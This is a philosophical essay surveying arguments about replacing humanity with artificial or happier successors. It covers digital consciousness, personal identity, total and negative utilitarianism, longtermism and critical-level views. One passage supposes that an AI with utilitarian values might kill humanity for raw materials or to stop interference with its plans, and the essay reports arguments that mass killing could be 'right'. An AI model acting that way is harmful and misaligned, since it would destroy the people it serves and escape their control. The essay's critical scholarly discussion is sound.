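Humans may be worth keeping for the sake of variety, even if other creatures would be happier. People have better lives than pandas, but we don't think pandas should therefore die out. Shiller agrees that something valuable would be lost if we filled the Earth with identical artificial creatures, however happy they were. But he argues that designers could create far more variety than humanity contains, because human beings have similar bodies, minds and goals.

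*Replication Ethics* (2017) asks how to value sets of very similar lives, and it supports both sides of the argument over replacement. An additional life might add less value, or none, if it closely resembles existing ones. The paper urges caution about applying this idea to us, since any sensible measure may show that the lives of any two humans in the near future are infinitely far apart. It also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary creature that benefits more from resources than anyone else does. Valuing variety, if anything, strengthens the case for feeding the monster, because it is unique and we resemble each other, so variety alone would not protect humanity from being replaced by a sufficiently unusual successor.

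*Eigenism* (2026) considers the same worry about efficiency, that the resources for one fragile human life could support many contented digital minds. It holds that individuals, whether human or artificial, carry the most moral weight in a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it. We should therefore ask how a vast number of generic AIs would relate to the pattern of life that already exists. This is a fair response to a plan to mass-produce minds, but Shiller wants his successors to be varied. The view may also disadvantage ordinary people, if someone much like their neighbours carries less weight than an eccentric.

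If someone values natural variety more than the artificial kind, Shiller replies that humanity has done enormous damage to it, and that a large artificial population could use some of the Earth's resources and return the rest of the planet to nature. This fits badly with one of his footnotes, where he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, to end the suffering of wild animals and free up more resources for artificial creatures. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings who will be worse off just to make the world more diverse.

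Finally, Shiller allows that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. This concedes more than he suggests, because humanity would not then be extinct, and he would be arguing instead for a much smaller human population. The people in these communities would also be worse off than the successors and would exist for the sake of diversity, which he has just called unfair. What counts as a token number also depends on the total population, so if the successors spread across the solar system, ten billion people on Earth might qualify.

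### Three exits for sceptics

At the end of his paper, Shiller says that we can read the argument as a *reductio* of its assumptions. A reductio shows that at least one of a set of claims is false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Shiller accepts the argument's conclusion and writes that we need only have "the grace to step out of the way". But he says readers who find it unacceptable should work out which assumption to give up, and he suggests three candidates.

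People who find replacement abhorrent could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. Shiller calls this very reasonable, especially the second claim. In *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* (2022), he expects no expert consensus on consciousness any time soon, and warns that if the public wrongly decides that early digital minds are conscious, the future intelligent population may consist mostly of "zombies", beings with no experiences at all. That is a strong practical reason not to replace anyone yet. But as he points out, it doesn't answer the moral question, and these opponents would have to change their minds if science ever showed that artificial minds were conscious.

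Sceptics could also say that something valuable about us cannot be replaced, but Shiller asks what that could be. No artificial creature could, by definition, be the product of undirected nature, but he thinks it would be ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Published replies to him are scarce, and a PhilArchive list of works that cite his paper has only one entry, Finneron-Burns's essay on the meaning of "humanity". She repeats his challenge that people who doubt his conclusion have to explain why human bodies matter, apart from what humans can do. Following Williams, she suggests that it might matter *to us* that our own kind does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. Shiller would call this an attachment, and he compares attachments to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

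In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and want artificial successors only if we face extinction anyway. They also report the philosopher Murphy's warning to people who think humanity should continue because human life greatly benefits those who live it. If our descendants could benefit even more by moving away from human nature, the same reasoning may favour the end of humanity.

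The last way to avoid Shiller's conclusion is to say that we owe future generations very little, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. But sceptics do not have to go nearly that far. They can accept the Future Nonmaleficence Principle and still reject the step from it to the Future Beneficence Principle. They can think that we must not leave a ruined planet, and even that we should make real sacrifices to leave a better one, without thinking that we should stop having descendants so that happier beings can exist.

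## What would successors have to be like for their future to have value?

Shiller's case for replacement assumes that engineers could make conscious successors. Lavazza and Vilaça want successors only as a safeguard. They ask what people should do if human extinction became unavoidable, for example because the climate had changed irreversibly or incurable viruses kept appearing. They propose building machines that would preserve some of humanity's value after the last people die. Whether that would be worth doing depends on what the machines would be like.

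### A safeguard against extinction

The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that if nothing beyond the Earth has value for its own sake, and human beings matter far more than other animals, then the end of humanity would take most of the value out of the universe. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude from this that people facing extinction should try to save what they can of that value. The threat would have to develop slowly, since nobody could build successors in the middle of a nuclear war, although a few might be built in advance.

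The successors would be humanoid robots that learn to resemble us. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, a mother whose daughter Josie is gravely ill plans for the robot Klara to study the girl and take her place. A robot that succeeded a particular person would similarly pick up that person's posture, voice, tastes and affections. The person would leave the robot a large store of memories as stories, images, sounds and even smells, but her mind would not be uploaded. Engineers would work out her main character traits from her life history. Other robots would succeed nobody in particular and start with general knowledge and typical human experiences.

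All the robots would share certain dispositions, presumably including rationality and an aversion to harming others. Somebody has to choose these dispositions and decide which people get a robot, because there would not be enough for everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young and exclude criminals. They also suggest that artists or old people might deserve priority because they have the richest inner lives. This is an odd reason, since the robots that copied them would probably have no inner lives. They doubt that a society of robots as gentle as Klara would flourish, because living together sometimes takes toughness.

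They don't expect voters to settle all this, so they would leave it to a machine-learning algorithm, which people could first vote to trust. Leading experts would train it to find the traits that best express the value of life on Earth and that would let the successors survive. But people who disagree about the best traits will also disagree about what the algorithm should be trained to find. Someone who thinks religious devotion is among humanity's best qualities will not want the same training as someone who thinks it a mistake. A vote could usefully end the argument in an emergency, but it would not make the algorithm neutral.

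### Erler and Glannon's objections

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that this plan accepts extinction too readily, when the effort that goes into successors could go into keeping people alive. He is especially doubtful that the plan would help if AI itself were the threat. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of finished successors might defeat a hostile superintelligence. Erler replies that friendly machines strong enough to protect the successors would presumably be strong enough to protect us.

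In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answer that people can work on both prevention and successors, and that successors are an insurance policy in case prevention fails. Erler had already called this a fair response, but it leaves open how to divide a limited budget. The insurance is also unusual because nobody who funded it would survive to benefit unless the successors were in some sense us.

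Erler also objects that a future of successors without conscious experience might have little value. Lavazza and Vilaça concede that such robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about us, but they think that part is worth having. The robots could treat each other well and add to knowledge, and might even restart life from chemicals and steer its evolution back towards beings like us. Erler imagines a world in which programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, keep advancing science, morality and culture while nobody is conscious of any of it. He doubts that such a world would have much value.

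The philosopher Walter Glannon also asked in a commentary whether creating successors could produce value at all. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that unconscious robots would have value as witnesses to what humans did, and as researchers who might one day produce conscious machines or new life. This makes the robots valuable mostly as a means, and much of their value depends on whether they eventually produce such machines or life. In their reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça associate consciousness with "value in the full sense", so their view is closer to his than the exchange suggests. They also propose hybrid successors that contain brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Organoids might improve the odds of consciousness, but they are living tissue, and the successors are supposed to inhabit a planet where carbon-based life can't survive.

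Glannon asked whether machines that could not go wrong would be superior to people who are free to do so. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that the successors would need enough freedom to adapt to a changed planet, and that their society might therefore turn out badly. Lavazza and Vilaça agree with Glannon that machine learning cannot guarantee successors much better than us, because it would work from human concepts. They also cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 resembled randomly chosen people on tests of personality and cooperation, as evidence that the successors might not be a categorically different kind of being. This evidence is weak, since a program trained on human writing would probably answer like a human whether or not it felt anything.

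### Who are "we"?

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks what "us" means when people warn that AI may kill us all, and whether the word could cover some AIs. The answer depends on what kind of thing each of us is. Animalists think each of us is a human organism. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, intentions, character or other mental states continue. If machines keep a patient's body alive after her mental life has ended for good, animalists can say she is still there, but on the psychological approach she is gone. Many people think that if a surgeon moved your brain into another body, you would go with it, which favours the psychological approach.

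Animalists can allow for evolution by counting as "us" any biological species that descends from ours in the right way, but not a computer. Sauchelli tests this view with a case in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people gradually replace everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Animalists have to call this extinction, even if these people carry on with their lives and later return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

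Supporters of the psychological approach disagree about whether a machine could be one of us. If the relevant kind of consciousness requires living tissue, no ordinary computer can be. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of, so on their view a suitable AI might count as one of us. If one did, the death of every *Homo sapiens* could be a catastrophe without being *our* extinction. Sauchelli does not choose between these theories, but he doubts that any current AI qualifies because he is not convinced that a machine can have our kind of consciousness.

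Even if some AIs did count as some of us, it would not follow that anyone now alive had survived. A baby born tomorrow will be one of us without being anyone who is alive today. People who hope to outlive humanity as machines need a particular machine to be *them*, which is much harder than for it to be one of us.

### The robot, the newcomer and the upload

Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Desire theorists think that people do well when they get what they want. Objective-list theorists think that things like knowledge, achievement and friendship are good for people even if they bring no pleasure.

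Suppose a robot has learned to imitate a woman called Ana so well that her friends can't tell the two apart, but it feels nothing. According to hedonism, nothing can be good or bad for this robot, and a trillion robots like it would add nothing to total welfare. Other theories may allow it some welfare. If wanting something only requires being in a state that guides behaviour, the robot can get what it wants, and perhaps it can also have knowledge and achievements. Erler accepts that this is coherent but asks how many of us would choose extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. I suspect very few would, but this more clearly supports the view that such goods are worth much less without experience than the stronger view that they are worthless. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts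 by Caviola and Saad (2025), most respondents doubted that computers could have welfare without experience, although Caviola and Saad think the respondents may have overlooked some of the arguments.

An animalist will say that Ana has not survived as the robot. The psychological approach might allow that she has because, as Erler notes, psychological continuity has never required an unbroken stream of consciousness. If memories and desires are purely functional states, Ana could in principle live on as a machine that feels nothing. But the robot learned about Ana from recordings and observation, as a biographer would, and a biographer does not become Ana by knowing everything about her. Any theory that requires her own mental states to continue in the robot will probably deny that she survives this kind of copying.

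If engineers built a conscious mind with no link to Ana or any other human being, it could enjoy itself, get what it wants and have friends. Its life could therefore go well on all three theories, perhaps much better than ours. But it could also suffer. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed leaned only slightly towards thinking that the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall. Some expected people to design these minds for happiness, while others feared that designers would neglect their welfare or that training would hurt them. On the total view, a civilisation of miserable digital minds would be worse than an empty planet. However well their lives went, no theory of personal identity implies that anyone now alive would have survived as one of them.

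Finally, suppose a technician destroys Ana's brain while scanning it, then runs a simulation that wakes up remembering her childhood. If the upload is conscious, its life can be as good as the newcomer's. It might also finish Ana's projects, which a desire theorist could count as good for Ana even if she is dead. If the upload is not conscious, it has no more welfare than the robot, even if it seems to describe its feelings sincerely.

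Functionalists who accept the psychological approach can say that Ana has survived. Animalists, and those who think her mind needed living tissue, will say that she died on the table. Copying is also a problem, because if the scan had left Ana unharmed, she would have gone home while the upload woke with the same memories, and one woman cannot be both of them. Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity is not what matters in survival, though someone about to undergo the scan may find that hard to believe.

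Erler calls extinction "benign" if humanity disappears but the individuals who belonged to it live on in another form. Whether uploading everyone would be benign therefore depends on which theory of personal identity is true. On the total view, this makes no difference to the value of the outcome. If Ana had a welfare of 40 before the scan and the upload adds 60, the total is 100 whether she lives on as the upload or dies and a new person takes her place.

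### Could we tell whether successors were conscious?

The robot and the newcomer might look exactly alike from the outside. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that the same system can be conscious according to one theory and unconscious according to another. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort the theories into levels, by whether consciousness depends on a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living thing or its dealings with its environment. They then combine a person's confidence in each level with evidence about a particular AI. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, and is not a measured range of probabilities.

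Shiller now works on this problem. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of 206 possible signs of consciousness various systems show, and assessed the answers from 13 perspectives. Starting from a probability of one in six for every system, they got 8% for the language models of 2024, about 50% for chickens and 85% for humans. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 0.6%. They deny that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious, because the starting probability was arbitrary. The evidence reduced the odds for those models by a little more than half, so someone who had started at 50% would end up at roughly 30%.

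*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 70% for 2100. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that conscious computers are possible in principle, though people who take the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. Respondents thought that brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first conscious computers would probably be machine-learning systems. The robots that Lavazza and Vilaça describe would be machine-learning systems too.

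This uncertainty is a much bigger problem for Shiller's plan than for theirs. If humanity is doomed anyway, the alternative to artificial successors is no successors, so little would be lost if they turned out to feel nothing. It would be much worse if they were conscious and suffering, with no humans left to notice.

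## Would a greater sum of welfare justify killing and replacing everyone?

Shiller wants humanity to die out gradually and comfortably, and he rules out the use of force. Force is harder to rule out if only the sum of welfare matters. Suppose the quickest way to a happier future were to kill everyone painlessly and replace them. Anyone who judges acts only by the total welfare they produce has to explain why that would be wrong, and traditional utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, have had trouble doing so.

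### The arithmetic of replacement

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines traditional total act-utilitarianism as a criterion of right action. An act is right if no other available act would result in a greater sum of positive minus negative well-being, and wrong otherwise.

Suppose ten people live on an island, and each can expect 40 more units of welfare. Someone could press a button that kills them painlessly in their sleep and creates ten other people, whose whole lives will contain 41 units each. The islanders' past welfare is the same either way, so we can leave it out. Sparing them yields 400 units and replacing them yields 410. If these are the only two options, total utilitarianism implies that pressing the button is right and sparing the islanders is wrong, because pressing it produces more welfare. If the newcomers could expect only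 40 units each, the totals would be equal and both acts would be right.

This calculation does include what the islanders lose, since sparing them scores 400 only because of their 40 units each. But it gives a newcomer's gain the same weight as an islander's loss, and some rival theories of value do not. Utilitarians usually add that killing causes grief and fear, which is a good reason not to kill one islander while nine others look on. That reason doesn't apply if all ten die in their sleep, because nobody remains to grieve or be afraid.

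The verdict depends on which options are available. If the newcomers could be settled on a second island and the islanders left alone, total welfare would be 810, and traditional utilitarianism would count killing the islanders as wrong. So it favours killing people only if they use something the newcomers need or would get in the newcomers' way, and no gentler option would produce as much welfare. Shiller's case for extinction similarly depends on scarcity.

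### From farm animals to everyone

Jamieson discussed this problem as the Replacement Argument in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* (1984), an early version of which he read at a conference in 1982. In his version, the replacements only have to be as happy as the people they replace. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, Jamieson reports that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because of this argument. They were also put off by the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

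Critics of utilitarianism already used smaller cases, such as a surgeon who kills one patient to give her organs to five others. That case differs because the five already exist and will die without the organs, while the newcomers on the island don't need rescuing. Farming is a closer parallel, since a farmer who kills a contented pig and breeds another just as contented seems to leave total welfare unchanged. Pluhar (1990), in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights*, examines the worry that utilitarians must approve of killing innocents whenever it would maximise utility.

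*Against Animal Replaceability* offers utilitarians a way to reject replacement, by holding that what follows from a sequence of actions does not count as a consequence of any single action in it. The second pig's happy life follows from killing the first pig and then breeding another, so it cannot justify the killing taken alone. This argument may protect the pig, but it does not protect the islanders, because a single press of the button both kills them and creates the newcomers. A farmer could also ask whether the whole sequence is right, and then the second pig's happiness would count again.

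According to Knutsson, philosophers have barely mentioned the argument about killing everyone since 1984. He revived it with two cases that draw partly on the writings of David Pearce. In *Suboptimal Earth*, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with others, such as genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future would then contain more well-being, though possibly only slightly more. In *Suboptimal Paradise*, the world is already a paradise with no suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

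The paradise is the more disturbing case. Someone might accept replacement on Earth as it is because they see it as an end to misery, but nobody in the paradise is miserable. Knutsson doesn't stipulate that the killing is painless in either case, and a large enough gain would outweigh even a painful death for everyone. Strictly speaking, he should add that no other act would produce more total welfare, since he allows that the new beings might live elsewhere, and we might then be able to stay on Earth.

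### Two kinds of utilitarian

Knutsson mainly compares traditional utilitarianism with negative utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if no available act would result in a smaller sum of suffering. The dead do not suffer, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that anyone who could painlessly kill everybody should do it. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem for his own view in 1955, and R. N. Smart used it against negative utilitarianism in 1958. Many people who repeat the objection prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that the objection gives them no reason for this preference, because traditional utilitarianism also implies that killing everyone would sometimes be right.

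He favours the negative view and denies that positive well-being exists. If he called a spa visit pleasant, he would mean only that it involved less discomfort than usual, and his main feeling after major accomplishments has been relief. Few people will recognise their own lives in this description, but the comparison between the two theories doesn't depend on it. The comparison also doesn't show that either theory is acceptable, so a reader who is appalled by what both imply can reject both.

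### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians respond to awkward cases by saying that the killing would not be so objectionable. Knutsson suggests that they could use Tännsjö's hopeful description of our happy successors, although as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never recommended killing anyone to bring that future about. He replies that negative utilitarians can likewise describe all the future torture that nobody would have to endure.

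Knutsson points out that traditional utilitarianism sometimes recommends killing everyone when negative utilitarianism does not. Suppose that people now alive would have 400 units of happiness and 50 of suffering if left alone, while their replacements would have 1,000 and 200. Replacement would raise the traditional total, happiness minus suffering, from 350 to 800, so it is right on the traditional theory. But it would also raise suffering from 50 to 200, so negative utilitarians must oppose it. Traditional utilitarians might say that their theory still recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does, but Knutsson doubts that there is a clear way to count situations.

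Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent something bad is easier to accept than killing to create something good. Vets put down animals in agony, and a police officer may shoot someone who is about to commit murder, but creating extra happy beings does not seem enough to justify killing anyone. That seems right, though his examples help the negative utilitarian less than he suggests. The animal is better off dead and the would-be murderer is threatening someone, but most of the people who would die to prevent future suffering are neither in agony nor a threat to anybody.

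Perhaps our horror at these cases is unreliable. Tännsjö argues that we recoil from killing one patient to save five partly because evolution has made us reluctant to use physical force at close quarters, which is morally irrelevant. In an appendix to the online version of the paper, Knutsson (2017) considers whether we fail to grasp how numerous or how happy our successors would be. He answers that we can describe the cases with fewer beings and ordinary levels of well-being. The case of the ten islanders is already like this, and killing them takes hardly more force than pressing a button, but it still seems terrible.

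### Would killing everyone ever be best in practice?

Utilitarians often reply that killing innocent people is very unlikely to produce the best results in practice. Someone who wants to replace humanity will usually achieve more by compromising with other people than by fighting them. Knutsson adds that, on some theories of rational choice, your decision is evidence about what similar agents will do in similar situations. If the universe is large enough to contain many such agents, killing everyone on Earth should make you expect more of them to do things you would hate.

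Knutsson thinks considerations like these help both kinds of utilitarian about equally. Negative utilitarians can add that if only humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering, and that even if all sentient life ended, creatures capable of suffering could evolve again. The practical obstacles don't clearly favour the traditional theory either. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and killing everyone with a pathogen would be extremely difficult. An advanced AI might manage it, but it might also create vast numbers of sentient beings as it spread through space. A negative utilitarian would most want to avoid that outcome, while a traditional utilitarian might hope for it if the new beings were happy.

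An AI with traditional utilitarian values might kill us to use our bodies as raw material, or because it expects us to interfere with its plans. Knutsson accepts that a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best even for traditional utilitarians, because a failed attempt at replacement could prevent enormous happiness or cause enormous suffering. But he thinks someone might one day be so confident of an AI's values that killing everyone would have the best expected results.

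If a utilitarian opposes killing and replacing everyone because the plan might fail, the wrongness of the killing depends on that risk. Most people think it would be wrong even if success were guaranteed. A utilitarian can reply that we should not trust our intuitions about guarantees, since nobody ever has one. That is a reason to be cautious about the thought experiment, but it doesn't explain how the killer would wrong the people who died.

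### Rules and dispositions against killing

Indirect act-utilitarians keep the same criterion of right action but deny that people should apply it case by case. They think we usually produce better results by following ordinary moral rules and developing a character that makes mass murder unthinkable. On their view, a good utilitarian would never kill everyone, even in Suboptimal Earth.

Knutsson's main objection is that the act could still be right. If killing everyone would maximise well-being, it meets the utilitarian criterion of rightness, whatever character people ought to have. He also argues that the best dispositions differ from person to person, and that it might be best for at least one president, dictator or corporate leader to be prepared to kill everyone if the stakes were high enough. If indirect utilitarians let people calculate in exceptional cases, this would surely be one.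 Negative utilitarians can also recommend rules against killing just as easily.

He is less convincing about the leaders. Suppose a thousand of them are prepared to kill everyone once they feel sure it is for the best, and only one will ever be right. Nobody can identify that one in advance, and any of the others could destroy the world by mistake, so a utilitarian has strong reason to want none of them to think this way. Still, if one of them did kill everyone and was right about the results, an indirect act-utilitarian would have to call the act right. A rule utilitarian could avoid this conclusion by judging acts by the best set of rules, but that means giving up act-utilitarianism.

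### Ten trillion lives a second

Knutsson's cases require only a slight gain in well-being. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives reasons to think that the amount at stake is enormous. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10<sup>17</sup>. That allows 10<sup>25</sup> minds for each star, or 10<sup>38</sup> in the supercluster. If each life lasts a century, every century that we delay colonising the supercluster means about 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> per second.

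Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate that does not assume computers can be people. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, each second of delay would still mean that more than ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) potential lives are lost, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more to utilitarians than speed, although these figures seem to imply that they should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of the future, whereas a catastrophe that prevents colonisation wastes nearly all of it. By this reasoning, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years. Bostrom therefore simplifies the utilitarian's goal to "Minimize existential risk!"

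He reaches a different conclusion for utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist already or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take perhaps 40 years from each person alive, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive now could live for billions of years, those people have an enormous interest in the necessary technology arriving before they die. These utilitarians must therefore balance the safety of technological development against its speed.

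Bostrom doesn't discuss killing anyone, and his emphasis on safety counts against most plans to do so, because a failed replacement could lose everything. But the same figures could support killing people who endangered colonisation. Even on the biological estimate, a billion years of colonisation would contain about 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would be worth ten billion lives on average, which is more than the number of people now alive. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, so there is good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have done so. But a traditional act-utilitarian who somehow knew that the risk estimate was correct would have no further objection to the killing.

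### The charge against longtermism

Bostrom's essay helped to inspire *longtermism*, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The Hinge of History*, republished by Common Dreams (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer (2021) worries about where this kind of thinking could lead. He credits Torres with the point that constantly thinking about existential risk can make all other problems look tiny and seem to justify almost anything that helps humanity survive and spread into space. Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes by appealing to the communist future, and the Nazis by appealing to their thousand-year Reich. Singer doesn't suggest that any current advocate of these ideas would condone atrocities, but he points out that Marx never imagined that a regime ruling in his name would terrorise its people.

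Singer accepts that future lives are valuable. Bramble (2023) recalls in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* that Singer wrote in 2013, with Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage, that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations. Singer worries about what people might do with this belief. He recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now, such as getting them out of poverty and into school. This is good advice when such options exist, but it doesn't settle what to do when the interests of present and future people conflict.

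People can also suffer from neglect. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer cites estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives, while the same amount adds about 300,000 future lives if spent on deflecting asteroids and a trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover. Hupfer argues that donors who repeatedly acted on such figures could abandon the world's poorest people. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* also accuses longtermists of drawing attention away from current suffering.

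### Do constraints and moral uncertainty answer it?

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that when the stakes are very high, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best. But they limit this principle to cases that require only minor personal sacrifices and involve no serious deontological side-constraints. In a footnote, they ask whether their view could justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine if the French Revolution led to a more liberal world. They think not, partly because a constraint against something so serious may be absolute or nearly so. They also think there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

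Like the utilitarian reply that killing is never best in practice, the point about France depends on the facts. The appeal to constraints goes further. Act-utilitarians cannot make it, but MacAskill can because, as Bramble notes, he rejects the view that the ends always justify the means.

As *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out, moderate deontologists allow even the most serious constraints to give way when enough is at stake. Suppose someone thinks it permissible to kill one person if a million others will live as a result. At that ratio, killing eight billion people would require 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> lives. On Bostrom's lower estimate, colonising the supercluster a quarter of an hour sooner would add that many. A moderate who accepts his figures therefore needs a reason not to count newly created lives towards the threshold in the same way as rescued ones.

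Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that small benefits to trillions of people may make an outcome vastly better without creating a comparably strong duty to act. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning could excuse too much, since a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also have made only a tiny difference to any other particular person's prospects.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, holds that distant future people already have rights against us if they are likely enough to exist, but that these rights are less stringent than those of people alive now. He still thinks their rights can sometimes override ours, so his view does not absolutely prohibit sacrificing present people.

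Longtermists can also appeal to moral uncertainty. Someone who thinks total utilitarianism is probably true should still allow for the possibility that mass killing is wrong however good its results. But if she multiplies the value at stake on each theory by her confidence in it, 10<sup>30</sup> lives may outweigh everything else, even if she is fairly doubtful about total utilitarianism. Giving each theory influence over her decisions in proportion to her confidence in it would protect existing people better. Sparing them would then be an easy compromise, because leaving them the Sun would use only one ten-trillionth of the stars in Bostrom's supercluster. A traditional utilitarian with no doubts might still refuse, since the Sun could power 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds.

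None of this does much for people who need help. Hupfer argues that repeatedly favouring the future can seriously harm people today, even if no single decision does. If longtermists treat the ban on harm as absolute, she says, they will have to give up longtermism, and if they let high stakes override it, the stakes will always be high enough to do so. They could escape this dilemma by making only the ban on killing absolute and denying that failing to help someone is a harm of the same kind. They would then have an answer to Suboptimal Earth, but their view would still permit letting people die of malaria for lack of a bednet.

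## Can a theory of value rank longer existing lives above new ones?

Deontological constraints don't change how the total view ranks outcomes. Someone who objects to replacement could instead challenge the ranking itself, claiming that a world in which existing people live on is better than one in which new people enjoy the same amount of welfare. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, thinks this opinion is widespread. He examines two theories that seem to support it and rejects both.

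### The pure case

Suppose five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. Arrhenius calls this replacement. In the alternative, life extension, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody follows them. Each year is equally good for whoever lives it, and nobody kills anyone in either world. The question is only which world is better.

Both worlds contain a trillion good years, so the total view ranks them equally. Arrhenius leaves out any value a long life might have in itself, because that value is what he wants to investigate.

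A simple way to favour extension is to rank outcomes by average lifetime welfare, which doubles when people live twice as long. But adding very bad lives to a population whose lives are even worse also raises the average, and this hardly improves the outcome. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, appeals to a fundamental right to carry on living and sees no moral difference between shortening a life and failing to extend it. Arrhenius finds it unsatisfactory simply to postulate such a right, which would make us complicit in the mass murder of old people whenever we failed to provide the means to keep them alive.

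Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, argues for ranking new lives above longer existing ones. He is a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is over a whole life. If we represent this with the square root of each person's years, two lives of 100 years score 10 + 10 = 20, while one life of 200 years scores only about 14. On this view, a new person's first century is worth more than an old person's second. But the usual reason for giving priority to the worse off is that they have a stronger claim to help, and someone who never exists is not badly off and has no claim.

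### Subtracting a critical level

Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984 and the philosopher John Broome later defended in a refined form, subtracts a fixed amount from every life before adding the lives up. In its simplest form, the value of a population of *n* people is

(u<sub>1</sub> − k) + (u<sub>2</sub> − k) + … + (u<sub>n</sub> − k)

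where each *u* is one person's lifetime welfare and *k*, the critical level, is greater than zero. Adding a life exactly at the critical level makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding a life between zero and *k* makes the world worse, although the life is good for the person who lives it.

To apply this to the pure case, let *n* be five billion, the number of people who could live for 200 years, and let *w* be the welfare of a 100-year life.

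- Replacement has a value of 2n(w − k) = 2nw − 2nk.
- Extension has a value of n(2w − k) = 2nw − nk.

Extension and replacement contain the same welfare, but replacement has twice as many lives from which to subtract the critical level *k*, so extension is better by *nk*. If *k* equals ten good years, the difference is equivalent to 50 billion good years.

Broome illustrates the view with a couple who can either extend their child's life or have another baby. In Arrhenius's version, the child will enjoy 80 very good years if the couple have no more children. If they have a second child, the first will live for only 41 years and the second for 80. Measured in good years, with a critical level of *k*, the single long life has a value of 80 − *k*, and the two lives together have a value of (41 − *k*) + (80 − *k*), or 121 − 2*k*. The long life is better only if *k* is more than 41. If *k* is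 40, the values are 40 and 41, so the couple should have the baby.

A life of forty very good years is much better than one barely worth living, and some cases require an even higher critical level, *k*. Whenever the second child would live as long as the first could have, *k* must exceed the welfare of the first child's shortened life. For example, if the first child would die at 60, *k* must be above 60.

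### The price of a high critical level

If the critical level is 45 good years, adding someone who lives for 40 good years lowers the value of the world by 5, and adding someone whose life is bad overall, with a welfare of −10, lowers it by 55. Adding that one miserable person would then be better than adding twelve people with 40 good years each, who would lower it by 60. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

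The view also implies what he calls the *Very Sadistic Conclusion*, that for any population of people with very bad lives, there is a worse population in which everyone has a good life. Suppose a thousand people suffer terribly, each with a welfare of −100. With a critical level of 45, their lives have a total value of −145,000. A population of 29,001 people who each enjoy forty good years has a value of −145,005, which is worse. If the first population were larger or suffered more, it would just take more people with good lives to make the second population worse.

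Any positive critical level has this implication. If the level is very low, however, the happy people in the example would have lives barely worth living, and some readers may accept the implication. Arrhenius finds it "utterly counterintuitive" if the level is high enough to protect the couple's first child.

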